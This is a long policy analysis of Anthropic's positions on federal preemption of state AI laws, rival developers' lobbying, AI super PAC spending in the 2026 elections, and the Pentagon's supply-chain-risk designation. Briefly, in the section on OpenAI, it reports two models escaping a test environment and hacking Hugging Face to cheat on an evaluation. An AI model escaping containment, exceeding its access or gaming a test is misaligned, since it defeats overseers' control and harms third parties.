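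If an evaluator found that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, SB 53 would require the developer to address that possibility in its safety framework, even if nobody had tried it yet. To block the model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge that the danger was imminent. The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who by then worked at the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

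Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He argued that it would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law, because it also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Stanciuc reported that it barred other agencies and officials from doing so too. The critics' case is that the draft would have added a demanding new procedure for stopping a model while removing several existing ways to do it. The procedure might have been an improvement if those had stayed in place.

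Hashim also complained that the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. With state frontier laws gone, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules. But he credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models escaping containment and automated AI research.

Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. An official who can halt a model at will can also threaten to do so for political ends, and Anthropic had spent much of 2026 in conflict with the Pentagon. But Congress could guard against abuse by letting the government act first and giving the developer a rapid hearing afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who had criticised Newsom's veto of SB 1047, preferred this approach because some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic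 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He added that the government could already get a model taken down in practice, though chaotically, as it had with Anthropic's Fable 5. In its June framework, Anthropic had suggested temporary orders for imminent catastrophic risks, and these orders would lapse unless a court upheld them.

### What Anthropic said it would revise

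Cimino answered the critics in a post that Mowshowitz quotes at length. He said that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language, as a few congressional offices had asked, and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted.

His firmest promise was that Anthropic would rewrite the preemption language to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the existing text already preserved whistleblower laws and common-law liability, and resolved ambiguities in favour of the states.

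He committed to less on the other points. He wrote that the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that "the power never gets used when it's needed", but he still wanted the Commerce Department to go to court and offered only to continue the discussion. He thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. He also said the draft left the government's other national security powers and export controls in place, which seems to conflict with Stanciuc's account that no other agency could suspend a model.

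Cimino gave a practical reason for including preemption. He said some members of Congress were deeply reluctant to pass a law that constrained neither the states nor the federal government. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on a framework by Senator Cantwell, argued on principle that a worthwhile federal law had to be a "unifying, preemptive statute". A bill that left every state law standing might therefore lose Republican support. Mowshowitz accepted that a draft bill is an opening offer, but worried that an organisation that opens with weak terms has little left to concede.

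Amodei later distanced himself from the text more than Cimino had. On December 7, he said that he had not read it and that the team had exceeded its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He described the document as less than a formal bill. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's unreserved endorsement of the draft in October. The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists considered an acceptable starting point that autumn, but much weaker evidence of what Amodei would have accepted.

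### Amodei's November outline

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published very different terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed basing legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of frontier development.

Developers would have to assess a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, before any release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release, according to a summary by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). Parekh compared the embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside banks. The government could also stop a model whose safeguards had not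 kept up with its capabilities, even if no risk was imminent, and Parekh thought this power came close to requiring a licence to train.

This reversed the October draft on its most criticised points. The draft had required an imminent danger and a lawsuit, whereas Amodei now favoured an agency that could act on capability thresholds through a defined administrative process. In June, Anthropic had been willing to let a strong federal law displace state rules on frontier testing. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, though "most" leaves room for some preemption. He also did not want compliance to shield companies from liability.

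Politicians and other companies had not readily agreed to the proposals. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, that they had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### The bills in Congress

None of the three serious frontier AI proposals before Congress on December 4, 2026, would preempt stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

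Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the closest to Amodei's November outline, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

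None of the three bills is law, and they may be harder to pass because they do not preempt state laws. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan said they were still talking. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but they will need the signature of Trump, who wants a single federal standard. In August, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that federal legislation was needed and warned that the dispute over state laws might keep it from passing.

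### Has the gap narrowed?

No trade group published a full set of terms comparable to Anthropic's. The middle column below combines positions that several groups took on the 2025 moratorium and the two California bills, so it does not match every group's position exactly.

| Question | Trade groups | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When may Congress override state law? | Immediately, even without federal rules | Only with a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks |
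| Which state laws would go? | Most civil laws that regulate AI | Rules on frontier testing, evaluators and related reporting |
| Could states be stricter? | No; one national standard | In most areas (since November 2026) |
| What would developers owe? | Limited disclosure, time to correct violations, penalties only for material failures | Independent testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block models |
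| Who is liable for misuse? | The user who intended the harm | Developers too; complying with federal law gives no immunity |

The two sides came closer for a while. By the summer of 2026, leading supporters of preemption such as Obernolte were willing to pair it with audits and incident reports. Anthropic's October draft also compromised, giving up the state frontier laws in exchange for a federal regime with weak powers. Trade groups that feared a patchwork of state laws could have found much to like in it.

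The backlash and Amodei's November outline then widened the gap again, and Anthropic's terms are now further from the trade groups' than they were in 2025, when Amodei would have traded state laws for a federal duty to disclose. Anthropic and the trade groups still agree that national rules would be useful, but a federal floor would not give the groups the single set of rules they want. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, spoke at an early December debate on preemption that included a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

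## How did other AI developers respond?

No other large developer is known to have endorsed SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all favoured the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, was the one prominent exception in the California disputes, having supported SB 1047. OpenAI later moved closer to Anthropic's view of state regulation, but only in the summer of 2026, after its models had escaped from a test and attacked another company. By then, donors linked to OpenAI and Anthropic were funding opposite sides in the midterm elections.

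### OpenAI's two letters

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener on August 21, 2024, the same day Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued mainly that the federal government should act instead of California. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would dilute that expertise by competing for the same few specialists. He would have left narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, to the states. He also quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state.

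Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would oversee them, but objected to California's involvement and did not call any particular duty unworkable. Kwon's letter gave Wiener almost nothing to negotiate over, because no amendment could have turned a state bill into a federal one, whereas Anthropic had sent the legislature a long list of specific changes a month earlier.

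Kwon's argument also depended on the federal government regulating frontier AI. He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI and to three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, the bills would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and funded AI education, but none of these measures would have required a frontier developer to follow a safety plan. President Trump revoked Biden's order five months later, and Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law as of December 2026. This record supports Amodei's doubt that Congress would act in time more than it supports Kwon's optimism.

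A year later, OpenAI tried a different approach. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He did not name the bill or ask for a veto. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models.

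Under Lehane's plan, OpenAI would therefore have satisfied California's rules largely through commitments it had already made. A reasonable argument for the plan was that a federal testing centre can use classified expertise that a state lacks. But agreeing to let an agency test a model does not by itself oblige a company to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers. The final law adopts the idea much more narrowly, letting developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

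Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that large companies could better afford. He warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California environmental law that builders often blame for delays.

OpenAI had also supported the ten-year moratorium, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (2025). In August 2025, after the Senate had rejected the moratorium 99–1, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named OpenAI, Meta and Google among the companies still pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

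### Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI

Meta also opposed SB 1047 in its own name. In 2024, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, sent Wiener a five-page letter criticising the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The second complaint was particular to Meta's business at the time, because Meta gave away the weights of its main models and so could not control what others did with them.

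Sherman's first complaint, about the lack of established practices, was close to one of Anthropic's. Anthropic had wanted the bill amended for that reason, while Meta wanted it rejected.

On SB 53, Meta was more restrained. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* observed in September 2025 that Silicon Valley no longer seemed to be "at war" with Wiener's legislation. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Meta spokesman Jim Cullinan told TechCrunch it was "a step in that direction", meaning towards balanced AI regulation, which was much weaker support than Anthropic's endorsement. Earlier in the year, the Senate Commerce Committee had listed Meta as a supporter of the moratorium.

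Google's own role in the California disputes is less well documented. Its ties to CCIA and Chamber of Progress, which fought both bills, suggest but don't prove what Google itself wanted. Its position on the moratorium is clearer, since Google is on the committee's list alongside Meta.

Microsoft publicly argued for the moratorium through its vice president Fred Humphries. The available sources do not show what position, if any, it took on SB 1047 or SB 53 in its own name.

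Musk broke with the other developers on SB 1047 in late August 2024, when he posted on X that California should probably pass the bill. Axios contrasted his position with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement was in one way stronger than Anthropic's, because Amodei had weighed the bill's benefits and drawbacks without asking anyone to pass it. But Musk was giving a personal opinion, and there is no sign that xAI lobbied for the bill. xAI's positions on SB 53 and the moratorium are not established, although SB 53's strictest duties apply to the company.

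### Did any developer follow Anthropic?

Meta commented favorably on SB 53 after the legislature had passed it, so the company may simply have been accepting what it expected to become law, although Newsom could still have vetoed the bill. This explanation better fits OpenAI's lobbying in late 2025 to bring New York's RAISE Act closer to SB 53, since Newsom had already signed SB 53 and OpenAI would have to follow it anyway.

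On August 21, 2026, two years after Kwon's letter, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for incidents such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had no need to request these duties if it only wanted to accept the existing law.

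The immediate cause seems to have been OpenAI's own experience. In July, two of its models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, reportedly to find information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI later paused some work on a forthcoming model, Astra, until it had better security. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 eleven months earlier persuaded OpenAI.

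OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller rivals would struggle to pay. OpenAI had already built some of these safeguards, at what it called great cost. But if California added the duties only to the requirements for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, most start-ups would escape them. Kimura thought the rules might both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary.

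ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes a September 2026 post in which Lehane set out OpenAI's position on uniform rules. OpenAI wanted mandatory national requirements for testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, along with shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself. It would also continue to support state legislation that "strengthens the broader AI safety ecosystem". This was a change from 2024, when Kwon wanted the federal government, not the states, to regulate frontier models. The new position also resembles the framework Anthropic had published in June, though two companies facing the same risks could have arrived at similar lists separately.

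That summer, OpenAI (2026) said it "strongly supports" California's SB 1119. This is weaker evidence of a change, because the bill protects children who use companion chatbots and does not deal with catastrophic risks.

Anthropic said in July 2026 that it had supported transparency laws in several states, but the available sources do not show that Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI endorsed the New York or Illinois laws before they passed. That same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter on a related issue, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026).

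### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

In August 2025, two weeks before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a group of investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a super PAC network with $100 million in funding. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. It planned to support industry-friendly candidates from both parties and oppose those it thought would hold the industry back. It said it would start work in four states, including California, New York and Illinois, the three states that later adopted the frontier laws at the centre of the preemption dispute.

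Leading the Future's founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 against politicians the cryptocurrency industry disliked. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake. The method works partly by scaring legislators, who may see a colleague lose and decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The Brockmans gave their own money, so the donation does not prove that OpenAI as a company endorsed everything the network did. But it does put Brockman at odds with OpenAI's later statements, because Leading the Future wanted one national rulebook to override state laws, while OpenAI was telling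 California to strengthen its own law.

Meta set up separate committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, to spend on state elections. This report does not establish how much they had spent by November 2026. The national totals below exclude state races, although *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate were trying to influence those races.

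### Anthropic's $40 million and Amodei's $1 million

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did. Anthropic complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million.

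Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the first donation to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in April. Reporters had widely assumed that the money would pay for election advertising, because the group has three allied super PACs. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. In July the company said that neither donation could be used to influence a federal, state or local election.

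The restriction matters, but it does not fully separate Anthropic's money from politics. Public First Action ran ads telling voters that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad can count as public education because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. Restricted donations can also free a group to spend other donors' money on campaigns. Tax rules generally require such a nonprofit to spend less than half its money on political activity, so a group that spends $40 million on education could spend nearly as much on elections if other donors supplied the money. It is not known whether Public First Action did so.

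Most of the group's money came from other donors. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). About $20 million arrived in the last ten days of the month, which the organisers attributed to anger at the other side's election spending.

Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported in July that Amodei had also given $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which could use it for campaign advertising. This was much less than the $25 million that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans had each put into Leading the Future.

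### The 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The biggest contest between the two networks was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future wanted to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. The table shows that race and the better-documented competitive races in November, with figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

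| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including money from a pro-data-centre super PAC | None reported | Graham lost |
| Montana 1 | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded |
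| North Carolina 1 | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | None reported | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25 | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8 | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2 | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

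Some of these sums vary between trackers. White puts AI spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $21.3 million from the two networks in the Bores race, about $2 million less than the table implies.

Bores's defeat was Leading the Future's most visible success, although Public First spent nearly twice as much and other outside groups also took part. It was a limited victory for opponents of regulation because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future could still hope that the cost of the fight would deter other legislators from writing a bill like the RAISE Act.

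Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Spending in safe seats raises a super PAC's success rate and may earn it some gratitude, but it rarely changes who wins.

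Party explains the November results better than AI regulation does. Democrats took both houses of Congress, and a Democrat won each of the six competitive November races in the table that had a Democratic candidate, whichever network had helped. Republicans backed by Public First lost in Florida and Alabama. Public First's description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" is therefore too strong.

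AI did influence some campaigns, but often through data centres, which were unpopular because of their demand for power and water. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and made the industry's support a liability. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes show that the industry's money could embarrass a candidate, but they are weak evidence of what the public thought of safety frameworks or preemption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

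### The September convergence

On September 12, 2026, in the middle of the campaign, Amodei published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a public warning about the technology's dangers. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed "working through".

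The agreement produced one concrete commitment. Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops, so they could watch its safety practices from inside. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The commitment went beyond anything SB 53 requires, but it was voluntary, so either company could withdraw it.

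Musk and Hassabis made no comparable promise in their posts. None of the three rivals agreed to a maximum rate of progress, a date for slowing down or a particular bill. Altman welcomed a federal framework and said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, but he said AI progress would still be rapid, though slower than it could be. Amodei's plan was also limited, because he thought US companies could slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese developers allowed.

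Meta, one of the five companies facing SB 53's strictest duties, did not join them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown. The three who agreed with Amodei had endorsed a goal, but their posts did not settle how much states should be allowed to regulate AI while Congress had passed no law, the question that had divided Anthropic from the trade groups since 2024.

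## How did federal officials respond, and what did the breaks cost Anthropic?

Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium annoyed Trump administration officials in 2025. The company faced far more serious trouble in 2026, when the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and a June order restricted foreign access to its models. Anthropic's breaks with the trade groups may have made some of this worse, but there is little evidence that they caused it. The Pentagon acted during a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Two courts have examined the Pentagon's reasons, and neither found that Anthropic's lobbying on legislation was one of them.

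### Friction in 2025

Albergotti reported that at a White House meeting in the spring of 2025, officials complained about Anthropic's efforts and its hiring of former Biden administration staff, such as Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. Ben Buchanan, another Biden official, was advising the company and had opposed Trump's deal to let Gulf states import advanced chips. Amodei had also annoyed White House staff by predicting that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

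Of these grievances, only the moratorium lobbying concerned legislation. Even if Anthropic had stayed silent about state laws, these officials would probably still have disliked it because of the people it employed and the forecasts it made.

Anthropic passed up one chance to improve relations. The Information reported that in June 2025 the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, but called off the hire and instead promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

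Federal agencies nevertheless bought more from Anthropic that summer. In June, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, gave Claude the highest level of cloud security clearance for unclassified work. In July, the month the Senate removed the moratorium, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, Anthropic reached a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. These dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government. Officials who wanted to punish the company for its lobbying could have withheld these deals.

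The criticism became public in the autumn, when Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Amodei responded to such criticism in his statement on American AI leadership. No agency is known to have cancelled a contract over the dispute.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic did lose contracts over a separate dispute, which began that autumn when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but insisted on keeping two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. He also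 thought existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, not just Anthropic's. The company's politics therefore don't explain why it faced this demand, but they might help explain how officials reacted when it refused.

Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

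At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies soon stopped using Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon that day.

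Hegseth issued two designations, each under a different procurement law, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The company challenged them in separate courts on March 9. In California, Lin suspended one designation on March 26, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. Its judges described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

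The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Several trade groups that usually opposed Anthropic had sided with it in court.

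Anthropic lost much of its business with the military, but other parts of the government kept working with it. In April, the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering to defend against hackers. Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials on April 17, and news reports that month said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

### The June order on foreign access

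In June 2026, the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, then later lifted the order. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) treated the government's ability to shut the company down as a risk for investors.

David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on such companies should have expected the government to intervene. He predicted that the two sides would make up within 48 hours and that the same thing would happen again six weeks later. He also thought that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries.

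No known evidence links the order to Anthropic's lobbying. The order came in the same month as the company's proposal for federal legislation, but Anthropic published policy proposals so often that almost any government action would have closely followed one. Linthicum said a sufficiently powerful model would alarm any government, whoever had built it. If he was right that OpenAI had reason to worry too, Anthropic's position on state laws was probably not the cause of the order.

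### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded its authority under the procurement law. The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memo by Michael, who feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government stopped disputing this and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

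Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic, and did not believe that officials really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. The day after it, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. In his memo, Michael also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

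The Washington appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He was also troubled by Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Neomi Rao agreed with him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

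The two courts viewed Claude's refusals differently. Lin noted that when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version made for national security work, and that Anthropic promptly fixed the problem. She found that the military version's limits on weapons and surveillance existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

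The rulings can both stand because they concern different designations under different laws. But the appeals ruling matters more for Anthropic's military business, because the designation it upheld bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

### Was the lobbying a cause?

Amodei made the most explicit claim that Anthropic's support for AI regulation hurt its standing with the Pentagon. In an internal memo on February 27, he told employees that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding to its red lines. The memo leaked to the press, and Michael later cited it in court. In the facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, support for regulation appears as a possible motive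 only in this memo.

The memo is weak evidence because Amodei was angry and was guessing at other people's reasons within hours of losing an important customer. Nothing in the record suggests that officials had seen the memo when they made the designation, so there is no evidence that it was their reason either.

Michael's memo gave different grounds. He objected to Anthropic's restrictions, to what he described as its demand for a role in approving operations, to its publicity during the negotiations, and to an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. He did not cite SB 53, the moratorium or any other legislation in the conclusion that Lin quoted. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned any legislation in the February 27 posts.

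The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic and Amodei had advocated AI safety for years and that officials acted only after the company refused to drop its restrictions. The government had an interest in arguing this, because punishing a company for its political views would be illegal. But the argument is consistent with Anthropic winning contracts in the summer of 2025, when its opposition to the moratorium was well known.

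Anthropic's main free-speech claim was broad enough to cover lobbying. The company accused the government of retaliating against it "for speaking on issues of AI safety and responsible AI use" (quoted in Özden, 2026, *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*). It also claimed retaliation under the First Amendment right to petition the government. Lin did not decide the petition claim. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing the Pentagon's position on surveillance and weapons.

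According to Stanciuc, the appeals court majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for more AI regulation. The judges generally deferred to the Pentagon, so their finding does not settle what motivated officials. But it is the only known judicial finding on the point, and Lin, who was much harsher on the government, did not attribute the designation to lobbying either.

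The breaks may still have made the punishment harsher. A customer that dislikes a contract can decline to buy, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Trump instead banned the company from the whole government. Some of his staff had regarded Anthropic as an obstacle since the moratorium fight, and a company with more friends in the White House might have had its contract canceled quietly. Some evidence points the other way: Hegseth was complimentary three days before the designation, and the White House was discussing Mythos with Amodei seven weeks after Trump's ban.

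There is no good example of an AI developer that kept the same two restrictions and criticised the Pentagon just as publicly but had never lobbied for regulation. Without that comparison, the claim that Anthropic's lobbying caused the designation is unsupported. The lobbying could plausibly have made the punishment harsher, but this is undocumented.

### The size of the losses

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Particle News reported for Anthropic around the start of June 2026. Anthropic risked losing much more revenue from defence contractors and other companies that feared offending the government. It told Lin that the full set of restrictions could eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of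 dollars".

That was a forecast by a company seeking a court order, and it assumed that all the restrictions would stay in force. Lin suspended most of them after a month. By September, Anthropic said it had already lost billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News, but the losses detailed in Lin's order are smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, but Lin did not say how many left.

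Sources differ on whether the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that it did, while the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk. Lin's ruling did not require the department to reverse that move.

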